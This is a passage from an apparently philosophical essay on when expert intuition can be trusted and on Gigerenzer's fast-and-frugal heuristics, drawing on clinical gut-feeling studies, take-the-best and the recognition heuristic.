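Long-range political forecasting seems to fail as well. Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion goes beyond Tetlock's evidence, because forecasters who wait ten years to learn whether they were right have few chances to improve, and so might fail even in a fairly regular world. We have a reason to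 expect share traders to fail before we look at their results, whereas much of the evidence that the political environment is irregular comes from the experts' failure itself.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but learns which bets pay off over time. The two conditions also do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often overlooked important facts and gave too much weight to how a player looked.

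### The physician who spread typhoid

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments in which this happens "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

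A hypothetical ward has 100 patients, five of whom would develop typhoid anyway. The physician picks twenty at random, predicts that they will develop it, and infects half of them by touch. About ten of his twenty predictions come true, while only about four of the other eighty patients fall ill. Anyone who saw only these figures, including the physician, would think he was remarkably good at predicting typhoid, and more experience would make him more confident and more dangerous.

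The problem would have come to light only if someone had asked him to write down his predictions and not touch the patients. Even a careful count of his successes would not have exposed it. Less dramatic versions of the problem are common. For example, a manager who gives the best training to the recruits he thinks most promising will probably see them do well, whether or not he is good at spotting promise.

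### Judges against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the psychologists had, but predicted better in almost every study.

Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study helps to explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the eleven scales of a personality test. The scores came from 861 patients whom other people had diagnosed independently. Goldberg then worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to each scale, and used those weights to build a model of that clinician. The model contained no knowledge of mental illness beyond what those weights captured. Yet on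 new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

A model that imitates a clinician can be more accurate than the clinician because people don't apply their own methods consistently. The same clinician may judge the same profile differently on another day. Suppose a clinician's usual weights, applied perfectly, would produce judgements that correlate 0.50 with the true diagnoses. If the clinician's actual judgements correlate 0.80 with those consistent ones, and the rest is random variation, they correlate only 0.50 × 0.80, or 0.40, with the true diagnoses. The model removes the random variation, which brings the correlation back to 0.50.

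A model of this kind also removes anything useful that the clinician noticed but fixed weights cannot capture, such as the meaning of an unusual combination of scores. If such insights had improved accuracy more than inconsistency reduced it, the clinicians would have outperformed the models. But the models' success came entirely from weights taken from the clinicians, so the clinicians had learnt something about which scores mattered. They would have been more accurate if they had applied their usual weights consistently.

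In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians with formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was better in 63, there was no difference in 65, and the clinician was better in 8. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, throat infections and suicide attempts.

Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from this that people are poor judges in general. Most of these tasks offered only weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. No study found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had used. With enough practice and good feedback, people usually find strong cues for themselves. Statistical analysis can also find weak cues, which a formula then applies the same way to every case. A later review by Karelaia and Hogarth found that this consistency accounted for much of the formulas' advantage.

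Formulas can also outperform people in extremely regular settings, where people make mistakes only because their attention lapses. Automatic trains at airports are an example. But to build a formula, researchers need a measurable outcome, many similar cases and some assurance that conditions won't change, so a commander outside a burning building rarely has one to consult.

### Doctors' gut feelings about infection

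According to *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care* (2026), up to 98 per cent of family doctors surveyed called intuition their main way of assessing patients with possible sepsis. Several research teams have asked doctors to record their gut feelings before the results are known, which avoids selective memory.

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported on 3,890 children who saw a doctor in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the child seemed seriously ill based on the history and examination and, separately, any gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had had the feeling about 13 of them, or 62 per cent (the sensitivity), and had not had it about 97 per cent of the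 children without a serious infection (the specificity). But serious infection was so rare that doctors were right about only 13 of the 120 children who gave them the feeling.

The feeling was most interesting when it conflicted with the examination. Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these had a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of the six, and with 44 healthy or mildly ill children. About 4 per cent of the children who prompted the feeling had a serious infection, compared with about 0.2 per cent of all 3,369. This estimate depends on only two children, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

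Some of this intuition came from the parents, since doctors were far more likely to have a gut feeling if a parent said the illness was unlike any the child had had before. Experienced doctors' feelings were no more accurate than their junior colleagues'. This may be because only about five in every thousand of these children had a serious infection, so a family doctor gets few chances to learn what one looks like early on.

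### What the feeling adds

A larger English study was less favourable. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and other signs of respiratory infection. Doctors and nurses had a gut feeling about one child in five. Within thirty days, 1.8 per cent of those children went into hospital, compared with 0.7 per cent of the rest. But the difference almost vanished once the researchers took account of other recorded information, such as wheezing and whether the child's chest drew inwards with each breath, so the gut feeling seemed to add nothing to these signs.

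The two studies may have measured different things. The English clinicians reported the feeling so often that many of them probably meant only that the child was ill. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at feelings that went against the clinical impression, as the Flanders study had. They again found no clear link with hospital admission, but that estimate was very imprecise.

A doctor's gut feeling can be reliable even if it adds no information to the recorded signs, because it may be how the doctor takes in those signs. For a reliabilist, that could be enough to justify the doctor's belief. But a clinic has reason to prefer a list of signs that predicts equally well, because it can check the list, teach it and apply it consistently. The English clinicians gave antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26 per cent of the others, so treatment depended a good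 deal on the feeling.

In *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*, Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022) tested whether intuition could improve a formula for predicting serious bacterial infection in feverish children at an emergency department in Latvia. One formula used six recorded signs. The other used four signs together with the doctor's gut feeling that something was wrong and sense of reassurance that the illness was mild. They then tried both on 188 children at six other hospitals. Given one child with a serious infection and one without, the first formula would rate the infected child as the greater risk 69 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reassurance may be the more useful of the two feelings. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports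 that it predicted the absence of serious infection, whereas the feeling that something was wrong was of limited value, especially when it came from trainees.

The most favourable recent result comes from a study of adults in Basel. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, asked senior emergency doctors to rate the chance of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10 after a short first assessment of each of 444 patients. On the same measure as in the Latvian study, adjusted for age and sex, the doctors scored 87 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the best blood test, for C-reactive protein, and 65 per cent for a standard warning score based on signs such as pulse and temperature. This is an imperfect comparison of intuition with a formula, because the doctors knew the patient's history and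 each alternative used much less information. Comparing the doctors with a formula that combined the history, vital signs and blood tests would have been a harder test of their intuition.

*Variation in management of febrile infants younger than 90 days across London* (2026) suggests that doctors' overall impressions may catch about as many serious infections in very young babies as formal guidelines do, with fewer false alarms.

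### Suspecting cancer

Cancer is a harder test, because family doctors rarely see it and the early symptoms are often vague. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reports a combined analysis of four studies, in which the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling. It also cites a Dutch study in which experience seemed to help. Among patients referred because of a gut feeling, 43 per cent had cancer if the doctor had more than fifteen years' experience, and 26 per cent if the doctor had less.

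Doctors' gut feelings still miss most cancers. *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice* (Yao, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023) puts their sensitivity at 40 per cent and their specificity at 85 per cent. If 115 of 10,000 patients with symptoms had cancer, doctors would have a gut feeling about 46 of them and about roughly 1,480 patients without it. Only 3 per cent of the gut feelings would be right. But 3 per cent is the risk at which British guidelines recommend urgent investigation, so even this weak signal could be worth acting on. The estimates come from only four studies, none of which met all the reviewers' standards.

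Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish family doctors about their feelings after consultations with 1,487 patients. When a doctor felt alarmed, the odds of a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease within two months were about five times as high, even after the researchers allowed for the patient's age and for symptoms associated with cancer, so the feeling did seem to add information. However, alarmed doctors also ordered more tests. Over six months, 62 per cent of the patients who had worried their doctors had laboratory tests, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Some diseases may have been found only because an uneasy doctor looked for them, while similar ones in other patients went undetected. This is a mild form of the typhoid physician's problem, although these doctors were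 finding illness, not causing it.

| Study | What the feeling was meant to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, all children | Serious infection | 62% | 97% | 11% |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, children who seemed not seriously ill | Serious infection | 33% | 99% | 4% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | Hospital admission within 30 days | 38% | 80% | 2% |
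| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | Cancer or other serious disease within two months | 59% | 79% | 12% |
| Yao and colleagues | Cancer | 40% | 85% | 3%, if 1.15% of patients have cancer |

In every row, most of the alarms were false, so they were better treated as reasons to investigate than as diagnoses.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Accurate and inaccurate intuitions may feel the same. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from interviews and field exercises. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the candidate would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet the next candidate's performance seemed just as easy to predict. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

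Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. A candidate's firm voice, upright bearing and ready answers may all suggest a leader. But if all three come from the same self-assurance, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and self-assurance may have little to do with leading soldiers in battle.

Another of Kahneman and Klein's examples concerns Julie, a student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people asked to guess her average grade immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading, so if she read better than 98 per cent of children, they place her grades at about the same level. But if the correlation between early reading and later grades were 0.3, the best guess would put her ahead of only about 73 per cent of students. The intuitive answer feels right because it matches the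 evidence so closely, and people can't tell from that feeling that the evidence is weak.

Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90 per cent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. There may therefore be many real cases like that of Markie's two prospectors, whose impressions were equally clear though only one had any skill.

The strength of an impression is sometimes informative. The doctors in Basel typically rated their suspicion of a bacterial infection at 8.2 out of 10 for patients who had one and 2.3 for patients with a viral infection. Emergency doctors can often find out the results of laboratory cultures, so they have a chance to learn how reliable their suspicions are. But a doctor needs to know that a task offers this chance before relying on the strength of a suspicion, and the suspicion itself doesn't provide that knowledge.

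### Skill at one task only

The Basel doctors also judged whether each of the same patients had a more than 50 per cent chance of dying within thirty days. They said yes for 82 patients, of whom 16 died, and no for another 12 who died. Their answers were better than guesses, but they were much too pessimistic about the patients they expected to die. Death within a month depends partly on later treatment and complications, and an emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who has moved to another ward.

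Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven skill, which they call fractionated expertise, is the rule among professionals. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which research had found real expertise, including livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots. He also listed occupations in which experienced people did poorly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may judge correctly that a firm will prosper but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

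People in these professions can easily misjudge where their skill ends, because their confidence comes from real skill at a related task. Klein finds this less common among weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, face consequences for their mistakes and often refuse to give opinions outside their field.

This also gives a hospital some practical help with the generality problem. A nurse who is excellent at spotting infection might be poor at predicting which babies will need surgery, so the hospital would have to count the two kinds of judgment separately.

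### Did the experts need the research?

Researchers used reasoning to discover when intuition can be trusted. They compared predictions with outcomes, modelled how people made judgements and looked for what the successful professions had in common. Nobody could have found the answer by consulting their own confidence, as Kahneman's experience in the army shows. In that respect, the evidence supports the public demand that somebody have reasons to think a judgement is reliable.

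But chess masters were finding good moves before de Groot studied them, and fire commanders were getting their crews out of dangerous buildings before Klein asked them how. As with the neonatal nurses, it is more natural to say that the experts already had a justification, which the research revealed, than that the research gave them one.

The public demand is more convincing as a rule for deciding whose intuitions other people should rely on. A patient cannot observe a doctor's thinking, and the doctor's confidence and seniority are uncertain guides to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein suggest asking whether the task has cues that correlate with the outcome, and whether this person has had a good chance to learn them. A hospital can ask these questions before it has counted how often a doctor's hunches are right. The answers won't replace that count, since baseball scouts had plenty of practice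 and still judged badly, and studies of doctors disagree about whether experience makes gut feelings more accurate. But the hospital can use the answers to identify which hunches are worth testing and which ones it has no reason to trust in the meantime.

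## Do heuristics that work need a rational explanation?

A hospital can test a doctor's hunches without knowing how the doctor arrives at them. Suppose it finds that the doctor is right as often as colleagues who weigh every sign, and then learns that the doctor's method is crude. When two patients are waiting, the doctor looks for the most telling sign that only one of them has, sees that patient first and ignores everything else in both patients' notes. Many statisticians would call this bad reasoning because it throws away relevant evidence.

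Gigerenzer thinks the hospital should judge the method by its results. He considers a heuristic rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, whether or not it follows the rules of logic or probability. He calls this ecological rationality. It implies that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, since a rule that works in one place may fail in another. His critics respond with the explanatory demand. They say that the success of a crude rule needs explaining, and that only logic and probability can explain it.

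### One good reason

Burglars and police officers with long experience seemed to judge houses by take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested this heuristic on judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They listed the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people and recorded nine cues for each, such as whether it had a football team in the top division. The validity of a cue is how often it gives the right answer when only one of the two cities has the feature. The football cue had a validity of 87 per cent.

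Someone who has heard of both cities applies take-the-best like this:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If only one city has the feature, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the cue with the next highest validity. If the cues run out, guess.

For Hamburg and Cologne, the search ends at the fifth cue.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
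| National capital | 100% | No | No | Continue |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| Top-division football team | 87% | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| On the Intercity railway line | 78% | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No | Choose Hamburg |

This is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million people and Cologne 950,000. The next cue is whether the city's number plates begin with a single letter. It favours Cologne, but take-the-best stops before reaching it. Anyone who counted all the features would find five for each city and have to guess.

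The same rule gives the wrong answer for Essen and Dortmund. The cities match on the first two cues, but only Dortmund had a top-division football team, so take-the-best selects Dortmund as the larger city, although Essen had about 28,000 more people.

Take-the-best uses only the first cue on its list that differs between the options, however many later cues point the other way. The decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa had called a closely related rule "naively simple" and predicted that it would rarely pass a test of reasonableness, but they did not report such a test.

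### The contests with regression

The main rival to take-the-best was multiple regression, a standard statistical method. It weights the cues to fit the known populations as closely as possible, then adds up the weighted cues to estimate each city's size. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about them. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 possible questions. Averaged over these levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8 per cent of the time and regression 65.7 per cent, though take-the-best looked up less than a third of the available facts.

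Two other ways of adding up cues scored only about 62 per cent. They sometimes ranked a city the person had never heard of above a familiar one, because the familiar city lacked so many features. When the researchers prevented this, the gap disappeared. The contest therefore partly measured the value of recognising a name.

The design also had a flaw, though it favoured regression. The researchers set the regression weights using the same cities on which they tested the method. A method can do well on such a test by fitting peculiarities of those cases that don't help it predict new ones. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore collected 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and how long different mammals sleep. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a set and tested it on the other half. Their third method, tallying, counts the cues in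 favour of each option, weighting them all equally.

| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best method for the cases it was fitted to and the worst for new ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton report in *Homo Heuristicus* that experienced decision theorists, asked to guess the result beforehand, consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

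These results refute the idea that people use simple rules only to save effort and always lose accuracy by doing so. They don't show that take-the-best can beat the laws of probability, because multiple regression isn't one of those laws. Regression assumes that the effects of the cues add together, which is often false.

### How ignoring information can help

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain the success of simple rules by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

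total error = bias² + variance + noise

When a method learns from many samples of the same size, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose a ward admits ten babies a week on average, and two managers forecast admissions from a few weeks of records. The first uses an elaborate method and forecasts 4, 10 or 16, depending on which weeks she saw. Her average forecast is right, so her bias is zero, but her variance is 24. The second uses a crude method and forecasts 7, 8 or 9. His average forecast is two too low, which gives a squared bias of 4, but his variance is only about 0.7. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, his mean squared error is about 4.7 and hers is 24.

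With several years of records, the first manager might forecast 9, 10 or 11, and her error would fall to about 0.7. More records would not reduce the second manager's bias, so her forecasts would now be better than his. A simple rule is therefore most likely to do better when people must learn from a few noisy cases.

Experienced retail managers use the simple rule that a customer who has bought nothing for a certain period, such as nine months, is unlikely to return. Wübben and Wangenheim compared this rule with a complex statistical model of buying habits, fitted to 40 weeks of purchases. Over the next 40 weeks, the rule correctly classified 83 per cent of clothing customers, 77 per cent of airline customers and 77 per cent of music customers, compared with 75, 74 and 77 per cent for the model.

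Take-the-best ignores most of the cues, and it also ignores how the cues overlap. If nearly every city with a football team is also on the Intercity line, the second fact adds little to the first. A more careful version accounts for this by working out, at each step, which cue is best for the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Mathematicians have proved that the careful version fits known cases better. But it was worse than ordinary take-the-best at predicting the sizes of German cities that were not used to fit it, because the estimates it needs vary so much from sample to sample.

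Gigerenzer and Brighton also invented an environment in which the cues don't overlap at all. There the careful version predicted better, even though take-the-best had no bias. The difference again came almost entirely from variance. This makes it harder to defend heuristics by saying that simple rules are more robust, because whether they are depends on the environment and on how many cases a person has seen.

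### Recognising half the names

Even complete ignorance of some options can be useful. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, describe the recognition heuristic, in which someone who recognises only one of two things infers that it scores higher on whatever they are judging. The heuristic works only where recognition correlates with the quality being judged.

In their example, three Parisian sisters face a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none and has to guess. The eldest has been studying and recognises them all. The middle sister recognises 50, having overheard their names at her parents' parties. When she recognises only one city in a pair, that city is the larger 80 per cent of the time. When she or her elder sister recognises both, their knowledge of the cities gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The middle sister's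 results on all possible pairs would be as follows.

| Cities she recognises | Number of pairs | Expected success | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 67.6% | 3,347.5 |

The eldest sister, who can never use the heuristic, scores 60 per cent, and the youngest scores 50. In general, if a person recognises *n* of *N* objects, recognition is right with probability *α* and knowledge with probability *β*, the expected share of correct answers is:

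2 × (*n*/*N*) × ((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) × *α* + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × ((*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) × ½ + (*n*/*N*) × ((*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) × *β*

The three terms cover pairs in which the person recognises one object, neither object and both objects, respectively. If *α* and *β* stay the same as a person learns more names, knowing fewer names can be an advantage whenever *α* is greater than *β*.

In real life they would not stay the same, because people usually hear of large cities before small ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore simulated someone who learns the names of the 83 German cities in order of how many students in Chicago had heard of them. A program given two useful facts about every city it recognised still did worse when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised only 23. When it was given nine facts about each, the advantage of recognising fewer cities nearly disappeared.

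People do seem to reason this way. In one experiment, 22 students in Chicago chose the city they recognised in 90 per cent of the pairs where they recognised only one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report in *The recognition heuristic* that a substantial proportion of people consistently choose the option they recognise, even when they know something that favours the other one.

Recognition works as a guide to a city's size because newspapers write more about large cities than small ones, and people tend to recognise names they have read or heard often. This explanation also suggests that recognition will fail when a city is famous for something other than its size. For example, someone who has heard of Chernobyl because of the accident there, but not of Dnipro, a Ukrainian city of about a million people, will wrongly pick Chernobyl as the larger city.

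The eldest sister has lost some evidence as well as gained some, so the example of the sisters doesn't show that evidence can be harmful. The middle sister had heard by chance of mostly large cities, so not recognizing a city's name suggested that it was small. The eldest learnt every name from a book and can no longer tell which ones she would have picked up anyway. If she remembered which names she had known before she began to study, she could use that as well as her other knowledge.

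### Why a bird's wing works

In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) argue that Gigerenzer has misunderstood what rational norms are for. He attacks the idea that people carry out elaborate probability calculations in their heads. They agree that people mostly don't, but they think few economists or biologists ever supposed otherwise. Such researchers use probability to describe behaviour and explain why it succeeds, just as aerodynamics explains why a bird's wing is a good shape even though birds don't do the calculations.

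One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is a baseball fielder, who can catch a high ball by fixing her eyes on it and adjusting her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. She doesn't need to know the ball's speed or spin, or allow for the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite evidence that players rely on heuristics of this kind, and that dogs use the same one to catch a Frisbee.

Geometry explains why the rule works. If the fielder keeps looking up at the ball at 45 degrees, her horizontal distance from it always equals its height above her eyes. As the ball falls from 20 metres to 10, that distance also shrinks from 20 metres to 10, and both reach zero together. The rule fails while the ball is still rising, because she would have to get further away from it to keep the angle constant. At that stage players need a different rule, which is to run so that the image of the ball rises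 at a constant rate. A fielder can use either rule without knowing any of this.

Chater and colleagues recommend a general method for finding such explanations, which the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. The researcher specifies the goal of a mental process, describes the environment and, if necessary, makes minimal assumptions about mental limits. She then works out mathematically what the best behaviour would be and compares it with what people or animals do. If the two don't match, she revises her description of the goal, the environment or the limits and tries again. Suppose a small bird keeps going to a bush that supplies less food on average than another. The researcher might notice that the poorer bush is more dependable, and that one bad day could kill the bird overnight. She would then revise her description of the bird's goal to include avoiding a very bad day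 as well as finding a lot of food.

Anyone who can keep revising the goal could probably make almost any behaviour look rational. A revision is convincing only if it also predicts something new, such as that the bird will take more risks on warm nights.

Chater and colleagues also ran their own contest, in which take-the-best and four standard models from psychology and artificial intelligence compared German cities. Two of the four models judged a new pair of cities by its resemblance to stored pairs, one was a small neural network, and one was a decision tree. Take-the-best did better than the others after little training and almost as well after a lot. Chater and colleagues concluded that the results were too close to favour take-the-best as an account of how people think. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the final test included the pairs used in training, which favours models that memorise.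 When Brighton tested the models only on new cases, take-the-best beat all the others, however much training they had received.

The reply is a good answer to the contest, but it doesn't address the main argument. Chater and colleagues think the success of take-the-best, however impressive, is "left unexplained" until somebody shows why the rule suits its environment. Psychologists, for example, had a successful rule for how animals learn to associate events before anyone showed that it approximates a sound way of judging causes. Saying that evolution or learning favours successful rules doesn't explain why they succeed, because it takes for granted that some do.

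### What probability says about take-the-best

Gigerenzer's own colleagues have supplied explanations of the required kind. In 2006, Katsikopoulos and Martignon identified conditions in which take-the-best is the best possible method. Suppose three cues have validities of 90, 75 and 70 per cent, and are independent of one another, given which city is larger. Their odds of being right are 9 to 1, 3 to 1 and 7 to 3. If the best cue favours one city and the other two favour its rival, we multiply the odds of those two to get 7 to 1. This is less than 9 to 1, so the city favoured by the best cue is still more likely to be the larger one, and checking the other cues cannot change the answer.

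If the third cue had a validity of 80 per cent, its odds would be 4 to 1. The two weaker cues together would then favour the rival by 12 to 1, and anyone who stopped at the first cue would choose the less likely option. Take-the-best is therefore the best method for independent cues as long as the odds for each cue are greater than the product of the odds for all later cues.

The German cities don't meet this condition. The odds for having hosted an exposition are about 10 to 1, but the odds for a football team and an Intercity line multiply to about 24 to 1. The proof therefore can't explain why take-the-best does well there. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that it does well because it keeps variance low when a person has few cases to learn from. That explanation also uses statistics, so Chater and colleagues seem to be right that every good account of why take-the-best succeeds relies on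 the norms the rule appears to ignore.

### The cost of thinking

Rational analysis in its simplest form describes what someone with unlimited time would do. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) instead ask which of the methods available to a mind gives the best results after subtracting the time and effort it uses.

Suppose one cue gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time and all nine together give it 78 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns £1, and looking up each further cue costs the equivalent of a penny. The eight extra cues would cost 8 pence and be worth only 3, so it is rational to stop after the first. If a correct answer earned £10, the extra cues would be worth 30 pence, and it would be rational to look them all up. An approach like this can explain why people take more trouble choosing a mortgage than choosing a sandwich. Lieder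 and colleagues have also used it to explain why people who start from a rough guess and adjust it tend to stop too soon, since each further adjustment takes as much effort as the last but improves the guess by less.

Gigerenzer thinks accounts of this kind miss the most interesting cases. In the 20 data sets, take-the-best would have predicted better than regression even if looking up cues had taken no time or effort.

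In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offer an explanation that doesn't depend on saving effort. A Bayesian's starting assumptions are called a prior, and a strong prior takes a lot of evidence to shift. They proved that tallying and take-the-best give the same answers as a Bayesian whose prior is infinitely strong, so that no evidence about how the cues overlap can change it. Ordinary regression corresponds to having no such prior. In all their simulations, the best method lay between the two, giving less weight to uncertain information without ignoring it.

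If they are right, take-the-best beats regression because its built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments, and a person with enough time and the right prior would do better still. This fits the case of the eldest sister, who would have done better with more information about her own ignorance. This doesn't mean people should give up their heuristics, because finding the right strength for the prior takes data and calculation that a fielder or a doctor may not have.

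### Can experiments tell people how to reason?

A more philosophical objection to Gigerenzer's view is that experiments can show how people reason, but it seems they can't settle how people ought to reason. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) reply in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* that, in some important areas, research can show which methods people should use to reach their goals. They don't want psychology to replace the study of norms.

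Their main example concerns investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the best way to divide money among assets, given their expected returns and risks. He used a simpler rule for his own retirement savings, dividing the money equally. DeMiguel and colleagues later compared equal division with 14 supposedly optimal methods on seven investment problems. Equal division used no past prices, although the optimal methods had ten years of them to learn from. Equal division came first on one measure of financial success, second on another and fifth on a third, and none of the optimal methods consistently earned more.

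Gigerenzer and Sturm conclude from this that someone choosing among 50 funds should divide the money equally unless there are at least 500 years of data about them. This norm depends on the goal of getting better returns, but much good advice depends on a goal. Reliabilists make much the same claim about justification, where the goal is to have true beliefs rather than false ones.

However, no stock market has existed for 500 years, so researchers must have calculated that figure from a statistical model of how quickly estimates improve as data accumulate. The experiments show that equal division has worked, but predicting how long its advantage should last requires probability theory.

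Gigerenzer (2008) proposes treating some principles of logic and probability as tools, like heuristics, and asking where each one works. This is a sensible way to treat multiple regression. It is harder to see how it could apply to all of logic and arithmetic, because a researcher would need them to compare the tools. For example, showing that counting is unreliable in some environment would presumably require counting its failures.

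### Putting the cues in order

Take-the-best looks simple partly because its description starts with the cues already in order. To find the validity of the football cue, someone has to check all of the about one thousand pairs in which only one city has a team. The validities of having an Intercity line and being a state capital are 78 and 77 per cent, so a person learning from experience would need very many pairs to tell which cue is better.

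Newell and Shanks gave participants 60 trials to learn the order of four cues. The two weakest cues had validities of 70 and 69 per cent. Gigerenzer and Brighton similarly object that even someone with a perfect memory would have needed at least 100 trials to put those two in order. This may excuse the participants, but it also raises doubt about whether people outside the laboratory ever learn the order that take-the-best requires.

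Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig (2010), in *The robust beauty of ordinary information*, reply that a rough order will do. They tested take-the-best in 19 environments and found that it performed well even when it had learnt the order from very few cases, provided that it used each cue's full range of values and not just yes or no. They also asked people to guess whether each cue went with a higher or lower value of the quantity being judged. In most of the environments where they tried this, take-the-best did as well with those guesses as when it learnt from half of all the cases. Similarly, in the original contest between heuristics, a version that looked at the cues in random order was right only about one percentage point less often on average, though the gap grew to about four points for a person who knew everything about every city.

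So the order of the cues matters less than the description of take-the-best suggests, but people still need to know which way each cue points. In the study by Katsikopoulos and colleagues, people judged this by intuition, presumably drawing on what they already knew about the world.

### Who chooses the heuristic?

If every heuristic works in some places and fails in others, a person needs a way of choosing among them. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three influences on the choice. The first is memory. A visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who had heard of Andy Roddick but not of his opponent, Tommy Robredo, could have used the recognition heuristic to predict correctly that Roddick would win. Somebody who had heard of both couldn't use it, but might pick the one whose name came to mind faster. Somebody who knew several facts about each player could use take-the-best. The second influence is feedback,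 since people become more likely to use a heuristic that has worked for them. The third is the environment, because people seem to notice, at least roughly, whether a rule suits the task.

The evidence for this last ability is mixed. In a study by Pohl, recognising the name of a Swiss city was a good guide to its population, with a validity of 86 per cent, but almost useless for judging its distance from Interlaken, at 51 per cent. Some 89 per cent of participants relied on recognition for population but only 54 per cent for distance, which shows that many of them saw the difference. Still, about half used a rule that was no better than chance. This would do no harm to people who knew nothing else about the cities, since they would have had to guess anyway, but anyone who knew roughly where a city was would have done better to use that knowledge.

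None of these influences helps much in a really new environment. Memory limits which rules a person can use, but it doesn't show which will work, and the person hasn't yet had any feedback. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention a cautious rule for unfamiliar tasks, to keep looking until two cues favour the same option. It does well when cues take little effort to look up and nobody knows how good they are. But the person still has to recognise that the task is unfamiliar, and confidence is a poor guide to that.

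This matters for reliabilists, because the process that produces a belief arguably includes the choice of rule. Suppose two people use the recognition heuristic. One uses it only for questions about population and is right 86 per cent of the time. The other uses it equally often for population and distance, and is right 68.5 per cent of the time. On a question about population, they follow the same steps and reach the same answer. Whether they are equally justified depends on whether the relevant process is the rule or the person's habit of using it, which is the generality problem again.

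Explicit thinking is useful here. A person who asks why she has heard of a place can see that its fame might be related to its size but probably not to its distance from Interlaken. She doesn't need statistics for this, only a rough idea of how she comes to hear of places.

### What an explanation adds

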